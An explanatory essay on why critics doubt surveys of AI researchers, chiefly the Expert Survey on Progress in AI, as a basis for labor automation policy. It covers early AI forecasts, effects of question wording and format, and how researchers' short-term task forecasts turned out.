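# Why critics doubt surveys of AI researchers as a guide to labor automation policy

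## AI forecasts before 2016 and the first studies of their accuracy

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series of surveys in which researchers who publish at leading AI venues estimate when machines will be able to do various kinds of human work, up to and including all of it. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the survey with collaborators in 2016, 2022 and 2023 and has announced a later edition. The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents. People who want governments to prepare now for labor automation cite the results, and critics reply that the forecasts are too unreliable to act on.

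In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, their report on the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues define two terms that recur throughout the dispute. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is reached when machines could be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents in 2023 gave even odds of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116. Both definitions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption," which asks respondents to consider when machines could do the work rather than when employers would use them, which may happen much later or not at all.

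Critics make four objections to these surveys. The answers change with the wording of the question. Few of the invited researchers respond, and those who do may think differently from those who don't. The respondents are not economists, so they have no special knowledge of labor markets. Finally, past forecasts about AI were poor. This last objection is the oldest, and Grace and colleagues partly accept it. They write that their respondents are experts in AI research, "not AI forecasting", and may lack general forecasting skill.

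### What the early forecasters said

Much of the bad reputation of early AI forecasts goes back to one sentence by Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do", which turned out to be wrong. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the history of AI forecasts in 2016 for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaking organization, quoted the sentence in its original paragraph, where it reads rather differently. Simon was using comparative advantage to work out which jobs people would hold twenty years later.

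Comparative advantage is the principle that work should go to whoever is relatively better at it, even if somebody else is better at everything. Suppose a machine can process ten invoices an hour or settle two complaints, while a clerk can process one invoice or settle one complaint. The machine is faster at both, but the firm gives up five invoices for each complaint the machine settles and only one for each complaint the clerk settles. As long as machine time is scarce, the firm does best to keep the clerk on complaints. Simon used this reasoning when he expected people to keep work in rough and irregular surroundings (such as operating earth-moving equipment), some kinds of problem solving that nobody had reduced to a program, and face-to-face services.

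Simon's paragraph contains two forecasts, one about technology and one about jobs. The technology forecast failed, but the jobs forecast did much better. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judged that the predictions in Simon's essay "hold up remarkably well", though one admirer's reading of one essay four decades later is weak evidence. Simon did separate what machines could do from what people would still do for a living, much as the ESPAI later separated feasibility from adoption. His famous sentence was also not a forecast of HLMI, which requires machines to be cheaper as well as capable. Critics can fairly cite the sentence as a wrong date for a capability, but it is a poor example of a failed forecast about employment.

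The forecast attributed to Marvin Minsky, another pioneer of the field, is even more doubtful. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky in *Life* magazine as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it as soon as the article appeared, wrote a long rebuttal, and in a later interview called the quotation "made up". Darrach was certainly careless. His article misspells the name of the robot Shakey, calls Alan Turing "Ronald", and claims that Shakey could roam the moon for months at a time, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Muehlhauser could not establish what Minsky believed in 1970. Minsky's view in 1967 is less in doubt, because he wrote that year that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

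The mathematician I. J. Good also made forecasts that proved too optimistic, so the case for early over-optimism does not depend on Minsky. In 1962 Good guessed that machines would set off an explosive growth of science in about 1978. By 1970 Good had moved the date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to 1994, give or take ten years.

They also came from only a few people. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than their makers were "a long way in the future". John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, said at a 1961 panel discussion that the optimists had not converted him at all. Most early papers in the field gave no dates, and Muehlhauser suggests that doubters may have had less reason to write their doubts down. He puts the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973 and finds that later writers commonly exaggerate the hype. He also guesses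 that an outsider at the time who spent fewer than fifteen hours on the question, mostly talking to optimists, might well have shared their optimism, while someone who spent more than forty would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce.

### The poll of 1972

In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. The poll looks much more like a modern survey than anything by Simon or Good. One question was how many years would pass before a computing system showed intelligence at the adult human level. According to Muehlhauser, 27% said 20 years or less, 32% said between 20 and 50, and 42% said more than 50 (the figures are rounded).

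Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, pointed out that Michie's 1972 survey of computer scientists doesn't fit the usual story that early AI forecasts were too optimistic. The median answer for when AI would reach adult human intelligence was fifty years, or 2022. Respondents in almost all later surveys put human-level AI only thirty to forty years away, so the computer scientists of 1972 were, if anything, more cautious than their successors. In 2026, a median of 2022 does not look like hype either, however one defines adult human intelligence.

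The poll seems to have offered only five possible answers, so someone who thought thirty-five years likely may have had to round up to fifty. Nobody asked the respondents how confident they were. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, a short page on the poll, it is unclear whether Michie ran it. Michie presented the answers as samples of subjective opinion because forecasting lacked an objective basis.

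Muehlhauser thinks that few experts after about 1973 discussed anything like HLMI as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the early 1980s was about expert systems, programs that reproduce a specialist's decisions in one narrow field, and the main hope was that they would be commercially useful. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined has only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, all based on extrapolating computer power. The phrase "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel at which senior researchers warned their colleagues against promising too much. This record does not fit the view that the field kept announcing human-level machines every few years and never noticed that they failed to arrive.

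### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) was the first systematic attempt to study AI predictions as a group. Stuart Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. MIRI researchers had gathered 257 published predictions about AI going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year by which the predictor saw a 50% chance of human-level AI, or, if the text gave neither, whatever date it offered.

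Before turning to the data, Armstrong and Sotala give theoretical reasons to expect little accuracy from AI predictions. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when a problem recurs and can be broken into parts, when they agree about what they are looking at, and above all when they soon learn whether they were right. Predictions of human-level AI meet hardly any of these conditions, since the event is unique and most predictors never get any feedback. Armstrong and Sotala found only one condition clearly in the predictors' favor, which was that everybody expects some errors.

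Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished grind, which is a known quantity of work, from insight, which requires new ideas. People can estimate fairly well how long grind will take. Publishers' release dates for video games, for example, are often too hopeful but seldom absurd. New ideas don't arrive on a predictable schedule. Anyone who predicts when AI will arrive by extending a trend in computer speed is treating it as grind, and so needs to argue that no new insight is necessary. They found that predictors often left out that argument.

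The data seemed to support this pessimism. Predictions fifty years apart were common. Of 62 predictions classed as expert, 21 (34%) put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 classed as non-expert. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were indistinguishable from non-experts and from the failed predictors of the past. They also found that the predictions did not fit the so-called Maes-Garreau law, which says that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that could be checked fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

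The most damaging of these findings came from the comparison with non-experts. If years of work in AI don't make a researcher's predicted dates any different from a journalist's, there is little point in surveying researchers.

### The misread column

The comparison was a mistake. Grace (2016) explained how it happened in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, and both Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Katja Grace is also the first author of the ESPAI report, so she had an interest in the question, but her argument rests on counts that anyone could repeat from the published spreadsheet.

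The spreadsheet records how each person arrived at the prediction, such as by a causal model, a philosophical argument or the outside view, but has no column that separates experts from non-experts. One of the methods is "expert authority", which appears to cover both experts who offered an intuition without further justification and non-experts who relied on the opinion of experts. In the spreadsheet, 62 of the 95 predictions have this label and 33 do not, which are the numbers of "experts" and "non-experts" in the paper. Somebody had evidently mistaken the method label for a record of who was an expert, as Sotala thought must have happened.

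This classification mixed experts with non-experts. It counted AI researchers who argued from a model, such as Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel, as non-experts, and laymen who deferred to researchers, such as the *Life* journalist Brad Darrach, as experts. Five people, including I. J. Good and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups because they had given reasons on one occasion and none on another. These double entries made up only a little over a tenth of the data, and Grace found about ten other entries that were plainly doubtful. The classification therefore overlaps a good deal with one based on actual expertise, but not enough for the comparison to show much about expertise.

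Armstrong then redid the analysis for each group of predictors, and Grace published the figures, which are in the first two columns of numbers below. The last column comes from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, which uses an edited version of the same data and gives median dates for predictions made since 2000. People who work directly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human ability, are a separate group.

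| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2031 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

AI researchers expected human-level AI some fifty years sooner than the people in the "others" row, and about twenty years later than the futurists. Armstrong warned that the data were "incredibly sparse", so the percentages are weak evidence. But critics can no longer cite the 2012 paper as proof that experts and laypeople make the same predictions. The difference between groups gives defenders of the surveys only limited support, because it doesn't show which group is right. AGI researchers may give early dates because they know more, or because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work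 on it.

Other findings do not depend on the bad column. The predictions contradict one another by decades, so many of them must be wrong. The theoretical argument about missing feedback also stands, and it applies to the ESPAI's respondents as much as to Simon. The predictions still cluster, with 34 of the 95 falling 16 to 25 years ahead however one sorts them, and Armstrong still saw a preference for 10 to 25 years in every group except the "others". It is harder to say whether the cluster is a bias. *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, a 2015 page by AI Impacts, calls the evidence for such clustering weak and finds little sign that bias is the cause.

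The resemblance to failed predictions deserves more suspicion than it has received. A prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had already passed, so the fifteen failures leave out every early forecaster who named a later year, which would include most of the 1972 respondents.

### From old errors to today's forecasts

Even a correct analysis of these predictions would have rested on a narrow sample. Muehlhauser sorted 65 individual forecasts from the edited collection and found that about 70% came from three groups: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The people who collected the forecasts worked with MIRI, which had ties to the second group and had created the website that published most of the interviews. A search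 that started with machine-learning researchers might have found quite different forecasts. Patterns in this collection, including the 20-year cluster, may therefore reflect one social network more than AI researchers in general.

Critics can learn little from the record of long-range forecasting as a whole, according to Muehlhauser's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), which examined forecasts of ten years or more. Some old forecasts are easy to check, such as one from 1980 that put the world's population at 6.35 billion in 2000. Many others are too vague. For example, readers could disagree about whether a good chess program fulfills a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Forecasters also rarely stated how confident they were, which makes their accuracy hard to judge. Being right half the time is a good result for someone who claimed 50% confidence but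 a poor one for someone who claimed 90%. There is usually no simple baseline to compare the forecasts with either. Muehlhauser observed that most arguments on the subject consist of a few anecdotes about prescient or embarrassing forecasts.

Critics who cite Simon and Minsky are relying on forecasts that are hard to score. Neither man attached a probability to his famous prediction, and "substantially solved" is about as vague as "high-IQ". Respondents to the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) give probabilities that defined events will happen by stated years, so some of their answers can be checked against what happened.

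Critics who cite early over-optimism about AI are right that it existed. In AI Impacts' edited version of the *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, six predictions from before 1980 probably tended to expect AI sooner than later predictions did. But these were public statements that people chose to make, and the 1972 poll, with ten times as many respondents, shows no such optimism. AI Impacts guessed that volunteered statements give dates less than a decade earlier than survey answers, and that picking forecasters from an optimistic population shifts the median by around two decades. Surveys of AI researchers largely avoid the first bias but not the second, because people who doubt that AI will ever amount to much seldom make a career of it. This selection bias is a better reason than Simon's predictions to add some years to the ESPAI's dates, though the two-decade figure is only an estimate.

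Armstrong and Sotala concluded from their data that everyone should be far less certain about any date for AI, but greater uncertainty alone is no reason to expect AI later. If the year by which AI has a 50% chance of arriving stays at 2047 and the uncertainty around it grows, arrival in the 2030s becomes more likely, as does arrival in the 2080s. A critic who wants labor policy to wait has to show that the forecasts tend to be too early. The failed forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s are too few, and too unlike a survey, to show this.

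## How question wording moved the forecasts, 2016 to 2025

The objection about wording is easier to test than the one about old forecasts, because AI Impacts built an experiment into the ESPAI. It randomly assigned respondents to one of two questions about when machines could do everything people do. One group gave dates for HLMI, which concerns tasks, and the other for FAOL, which concerns occupations. Because the assignment was random, a large difference between the groups has to come from the questions or their context in the survey.

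The two definitions are otherwise nearly the same. For HLMI, Grace and colleagues wrote of machines that can accomplish "every task". For FAOL, they wrote that "for any occupation, machines could be built to carry out the task", using "task" to mean a whole occupation. Both groups of respondents also read an instruction to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

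| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents in 2023 | 1,714 | 774 |
| Told to assume no major disruption to science | Yes | No |
| Earlier questions | Tasks from a list of 39 | Particular occupations |
| 50% year, 2016 survey | 2061 | 2136 |
| 50% year, 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |
| 50% year, 2023 survey | 2047 | 2116 |
| 10% year, 2023 survey | 2027 | 2037 |

Each date comes from an aggregate forecast. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the three pairs of year and probability that each respondent gave, then averaged the curves year by year. The 50% year is the year when the average probability reaches 50%.

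The 2023 survey forecast full automation of labor (FAOL) much later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), although the definitions imply that FAOL should be at least as likely by any given year. HLMI means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, so if occupations consist of tasks, machines could also do every occupation. The forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, but Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recomputed the curves and found that FAOL did not reach 20% until 2051. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they do not know what accounts for it. Earlier rounds also showed a gap. When AI Impacts released the 2023 results, it remarked that the two questions had "as always" drawn very different answers.

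Respondents were randomly assigned one of the two questions, so the inconsistency is between groups and no individual contradicted themselves. But the same researchers would presumably have given dates about seventy years apart if they had been assigned the other question, which makes it hard to tell what the profession expects.

The FAOL date has also moved more than the HLMI date, shifting 28 years later between 2016 and 2022 and then 48 years earlier in a single year. This is partly because the FAOL curve is flatter. In Adamczewski's recomputation, the HLMI curve rises from 20% to 50% in 16 years, while the FAOL curve takes about 60 years and doesn't reach 80% until 2843. When a curve is that flat, a small change in people's probabilities moves the 50% year by decades.

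Wording cannot explain the shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, since the questions were almost identical. Grace and colleagues compared respondents in the two rounds who were given probabilities and asked for years. Forecasts for both high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) moved earlier, by more than chance would explain. Researchers' expectations did change between the surveys, a period that included ChatGPT's release, but the effects of wording leave the dates they expected in each year unclear.

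AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024, with more than 1,000 respondents, and has since published the results. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites that survey's median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics. Publications still cite the 2023 survey's dates for HLMI and FAOL. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods published in April, gives 2047 and 2116 as the latest dates from a large expert survey.

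### What might separate tasks from occupations

Only the HLMI group was told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so FAOL respondents may have allowed for wars or collapses that would delay everything. A rough calculation shows how likely they would have to consider such a disruption for this to explain the whole gap. Let q be the probability that science avoids one until 2047. If achieving HLMI also means achieving FAOL, the chance of FAOL by 2047 must be at least q times 50%. The survey estimate was below 20%, so q would have to be under 40%. The average respondent would have to think a disruption severe enough to stop automation more likely than not within 24 years. That is hard to believe of people answering a survey about AI progress, so the instruction probably explains only a small part of the gap.

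The order of the questions is a better candidate for explaining the later FAOL dates. Before they reached FAOL, respondents had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to name an occupation likely to be among the last automated and estimate when that would happen. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job they can think of may well give a later date for all jobs. The HLMI group had instead considered tasks such as folding laundry, and respondents gave 33 of the 39 tasks on that list at least even odds of being feasible within ten years. If question order explains the gap, the later date is arguably the more considered one, because full automation requires automating even the last occupation.

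After testing the questions on people who talked through their answers aloud, Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may picture physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks. The survey contains some evidence against this. Asked for an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, respondents most often named one in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77), healthcare practitioners (56), management (49) and the arts and media (39). If they had seen robotics as the obstacle, one would expect more of them to name plumbers and electricians. But AI researchers may have thought of their own work first, and the healthcare group includes surgeons, whose work is also physical.

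They also suggest that people read FAOL as requiring adoption, contrary to the plain wording of the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes this mistake, describing the FAOL estimate as one that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". If analysts writing a report on AI forecasting can misread the question, so can respondents hurrying through a questionnaire. The FAOL date would then be largely a forecast of how fast employers and governments change, made by people with no special knowledge of either.

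"Task" may also suggest something narrow and well specified, like translating a page. A machine could do many such tasks and still be unable to run a hospital department. "Every task" literally includes running the department, but respondents may not have read it that way. AI Impacts could test these explanations separately by changing one thing at a time, for instance by giving half of the FAOL group the instruction about disruption.

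Another result in the survey is closer to the HLMI forecast than to the FAOL forecast. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they entered it. Projecting that rate forward without acceleration gave a median of 19 years until the area reached human level, compared with 24 years from the HLMI question and 93 from the FAOL question. This only mildly supports the earlier HLMI date, because reaching human-level performance in one area of AI is a much smaller achievement than automating every job.

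### Naming a year or naming a probability

AI Impacts also varied the form of the answer. It gave half of the respondents fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and asked in how many years an event would become that likely. It gave the other half fixed years and asked for the probabilities. In 2023, the first group's answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away and the second group's put it 34 years away, although a person with a settled view would give the same forecast in either format. The second format also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

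Adamczewski lists the medians of the raw answers, before any curve-fitting.

| Median answer in 2023 | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

Respondents asked in how many years HLMI would have a given chance of arriving answered 5 years for a 10% chance and 20 years for a 50% chance. Those asked how likely HLMI was to arrive within a given number of years put the same probabilities twice as far away, giving 10% for 10 years and 50% for 40 years.

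The two groups disagreed about FAOL, but by less than their median answers suggest when quoted together. One group's median was a 50% chance in 70 years, and the other's was a 10% chance within 50 years. One person could consistently give both answers by expecting rapid progress in the two decades between. However, the first group also put a 10% chance at 40 years, and a straight line from there to 50% at 70 years gives about 23% at 50 years, more than twice the second group's figure.

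These answers also give little support to the 2116 date. People in the fixed-years format gave no probabilities for dates more than 50 years away, and their median at 50 years was only 10%. For most of them, the analysts had to extrapolate the date at which FAOL becomes 50% likely.

Question format seems to matter at least as much for a familiar job as for something as remote as the end of all human work. For retail salespeople, the median respondent who was given the year 2043 put the chance of automation by then at 50%. Among respondents asked to name the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier.

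In one respect, the format effect is the harder of the two for the survey's defenders to explain, because they can't say that the two halves of the sample had different events in mind. But it does less to weaken the case for preparing. In either format, the typical respondent saw at least a 30% chance of HLMI within twenty years, which is enough for a government to take seriously. Asking about occupations instead of tasks lowers that chance to 2%. A labor ministry would ask whether this could happen within the careers of people now in work, and the choice between "task" and "occupation" nearly decides the answer.

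Defenders of the surveys sometimes cite the average forecast, which gives even full automation of labor (FAOL) a 10% chance by 2037. A minority of respondents who gave very high probabilities pulls that average up. The median respondent put a 10% chance of FAOL 40 years away in one question format and 50 years away in the other. The average is still a legitimate summary, since a minority of experts may be right, but it is not what a typical AI researcher believes.

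### Whether to combine the answers

In a reanalysis published by AI Impacts in December 2024, Adamczewski proposed combining the HLMI and FAOL answers, with equal weight, into one forecast. It gives a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. He prefers quoting the range from 2048 to 2103 rather than 2073 alone.

His argument is mostly about readers, who he says will repeat a single number however the survey is reported and, if given two, will pick the one that suits them. He checked the first twenty papers that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 results, and seven gave at least one of the two dates. Six gave only HLMI, one gave both, and none gave only FAOL. Seven papers is a small sample, but the abstract of the original report states both dates, so the six papers left out a figure that was easy to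 find. People who have heard "AI researchers expect this by 2047" in an argument about jobs have probably heard only one of the two dates.

The merged date's meaning depends on why the two answers differ. If they are noisy estimates of when the same event will happen, averaging them is sensible. But if FAOL respondents were thinking of adoption, 2073 is an average of the dates of an invention and its universal use, and doesn't mark any particular event. Adamczewski replies that Grace and colleagues already merge the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, so anyone who objects to merging on principle should also object to their dates. This is a fair point, but those two formats concern the same event. He has only moderate confidence that combining the questions is an improvement.

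The merged forecast also changes the early years, which matter most to someone deciding whether to prepare now. The original method gives HLMI a 20% chance by 2031, while the merged curve does not reach 20% until 2048. Part of this 17-year delay comes from including FAOL, and part comes from how Adamczewski combined the responses. He took the median of respondents' probabilities in each year, where Grace and colleagues had taken the mean, and the median is not affected by how high the most confident minority goes. He reports very low confidence that the median is the better choice.

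Adamczewski mentions a more radical view in a footnote, attributed to "purists", that the experts have no stable opinion, rather than conflicting ones, and that the survey creates the answers it records. The spread of answers gives this view some support. For automation by 2048, a quarter of respondents gave a probability below 1% and another quarter gave one above 60%. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, the probabilities cluster near zero and near one, with few in between, so the average is close to almost nobody's answer. Respondents seem unaware of how far apart they are. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much their views on the timing of HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's, only 10% answered "a lot".

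Katja Grace concedes much of this. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, published in October 2025, she lists among its main weaknesses that the experts' predictions are "inconsistent and unreliable", and says the survey keeps several wordings to make the inconsistency visible. She argues that policy relies on guesses about the future in any case, even when a government does nothing about automation, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. She wants governments to respond with urgent, more careful analysis rather than act on the exact numbers.

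That is a good reason to run the survey, but it doesn't justify timing a policy by the results, such as scheduling a reform of unemployment insurance around 2047. The instability also gives little support to critics who want to wait. If the answers depend on the wording, critics who reject 2047 as an artifact shouldn't rely on 2116 either.

### A forecast of votes reported as a forecast of events

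The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025, had a different kind of wording problem. The institute described three scenarios for 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. In the slow one, it remains a useful assistant. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the first results, reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance.

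The institute had instead asked panelists to forecast what percentage of LEAP panelists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. That percentage can differ a great deal from the probability of the scenario. Suppose a panelist expects 80% of colleagues to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% to choose it if it isn't. A forecast of 23% then implies a 5% chance of rapid progress. If the panelist expects 50% and 5% instead, the same forecast implies a 40% chance.

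After readers pointed this out, the institute corrected its report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It had asked the question indirectly so that the forecasts could be scored by counting votes in 2030, when people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid. The institute also replied that its main findings rested on other evidence, which is true, since this was one of eighteen questions.

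The correction cannot fix the answers themselves. At least one respondent said afterwards that he had misread the question, and others on the panel probably did too, since even the institute's own staff mistook a vote share for a probability. In December 2025 the technology blogger Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025) also repeated the original version, reporting the 23% as the chance that the average expert gives to the event. Asking panelists directly for the probability, and separately for the vote, would have given the institute an opinion to report and a forecast to score.

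## How the researchers' shorter-term forecasts turned out, 2016 to 2026

It is too early to check forecasts for 2047 or 2116. But the ESPAI also includes questions about narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or winning at poker, and enough time has passed to check many of those forecasts. The 2016 survey covered 32 such tasks. For each one, respondents estimated the number of years until it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

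A common way to grade probability forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes. An event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, and a lower score is better. For example, the 2016 respondents gave about a 90% chance that a machine would soon play poker well enough to win the World Series, and about a 10% chance that one would write simple Python programs. Both happened. The first forecast scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and the second (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, for an average of 0.41. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

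### The 2016 panel

Patrick Levermore of Rethink Priorities, a research organization, graded the 2016 forecasts in February 2023. He estimated that the respondents had expected about nine of the 32 tasks to be done by then, and he judged that ten were. The forecasts scored 0.21, where lower is better. The score worsened to 0.26 when he made every date 1.5 times more distant, and to 0.29 when he made every date 1.5 times nearer. Critics who want to push the survey's dates back would need to show that researchers tend to expect things too soon, but the respondents did not do so on these tasks.

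Still, 0.21 is not an impressive score. Someone who knew only that ten of the 32 tasks would succeed, and so gave each a 31% chance, would also have scored 0.21. The respondents did have some idea of which tasks would come first. When Levermore randomly reassigned their forecasts among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, though this was a single unlucky draw, and the average over all such draws is about 0.27. About 70% of the respondents' score comes from six tasks that happened despite a forecast of only 10%. This is partly because Levermore rounded forecasts down. If the panel gave a task a 10% chance within three years and 50% within ten, he counted it as 10% throughout the years between.

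The grading also depended partly on judgment. Levermore's 90% range for the number of tasks achieved ran from 7 to 15. After readers objected, he reversed two verdicts, including one on the strategy game StarCraft, which a program had played better than 99.8% of humans but not better than the very best. The score worsened from 0.19 to 0.21. Counting a high school essay by Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which missed his cutoff, would have worsened it to 0.24. Changing the verdict on one task with a 10% forecast moves the score by 0.025, so about two such changes would close the gap between 0.21 and the 0.26 scored by the later dates. Counting the essay, however, would also have worsened the score for the later dates, from 0.26 to 0.29, and the original dates would still have done best.

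Forecasts are harder to judge when nobody attempts the task. The panel was confident that a machine would soon beat the best players of Angry Birds, a video game about knocking down towers with a catapult. None had by 2023, probably because no major laboratory had seriously tried. The survey had asked what laboratories could do, but Levermore could only count what they had done and disclosed.

### The 2022 panel

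The writer Scott Alexander graded the same forecasts in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) and at first judged them just as favorably. He found that the 2016 panel had predicted six tasks too early and six too late. But the forecasts from the 2022 survey, which asked a mostly new group of researchers the same questions, were far worse. The table gives the year by which each panel gave AI an even chance of success, and the year in which Alexander judged that AI had succeeded.

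| Task | 2016 panel | 2022 panel | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer factual questions that have no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a good high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
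| Fold laundry | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |

The 2022 panel's forecasts were too late for all nine tasks that AI had achieved. The panel had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening as early as they did. Several, including the poker task, had been achieved before the survey went out. Perhaps respondents assumed that anything on the list must still be undone. Alexander was able to check this using five tasks that, in his judges' view, ChatGPT achieved when it came out three months after the survey closed. Respondents had put those five between four and ten years away.

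The nine-out-of-nine result is less damning than it sounds, because the earliest date the 2022 panel gave for any task was 2024. When Alexander wrote in 2023, none of its forecasts could yet have proved too early. The eight very early arrivals are harder to excuse, since well-calibrated probabilities would have produced about three among 32 tasks. But five of the nine successes came with a single product, which makes them more like one large surprise than five separate ones. Alexander's grading is also inconsistent. He counts two tasks, including transcribing speech, as achieved when grading the 2016 panel but not the 2022 panel. Counting them both times would have made the 2022 panel look even worse.

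Alexander's explanation is that respondents mostly name a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as a few years for something easy or several decades for something very hard, rather than calculating a date. They would give the same number whenever someone asked. If AI masters a task in about 2022, people who said "six years" in 2016 turn out to be right, while people who said "six years" in 2022 turn out to be badly wrong.

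Comparing the two surveys tests this. If respondents held firm views about dates, their dates should have stayed the same between 2016 and 2022, apart from changes due to real news. If they were only giving a fixed number of years from the survey, every date should have moved six years later. The median shift was three years later, halfway between the two. Forecasts for three tasks moved much earlier, including proving publishable theorems, by 29 years, so respondents were not simply repeating numbers. Grace and colleagues found that forecasts for the 32 tasks moved one year earlier on average between the 2022 survey and the 2023 one, which followed ChatGPT's release. A fixed number of years would have moved them one year later. The habit seems real but weak enough for dramatic news to override it. If Alexander is right, the 2016 panel's good score owed a lot to luck and is little evidence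 that the same profession's forecasts for the 2040s will be accurate.

### Mathematics and manual work since 2023

The 2023 survey added some harder tasks. One was to solve a famous open problem in mathematics "without more input from humans", choosing from a list that might include the Millennium Prize problems (seven questions, each with a million-dollar prize). The respondents' combined forecast gave AI an even chance of doing this by 2050, 27 years after the survey. In the December 2024 survey, the median forecast for solving a famous open problem was about 2054, again about 30 years away.

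About three years later, in September 2026, an internal system at OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the motion of fluids can break down when the flow starts out smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that they can, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the company had its model attempt all six remaining Millennium problems, and as many as 10,000 agents at a time worked for about 88 hours. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI. The result is very close to the task in the survey.

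The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is more famous but fits the task less well. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to make the proof, which he released in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent programs had checked it (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). But the proof involved a good deal of human input, according to a *Quanta Magazine* report relayed by Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, which said Alpöge had guided Claude through months of repeated work.

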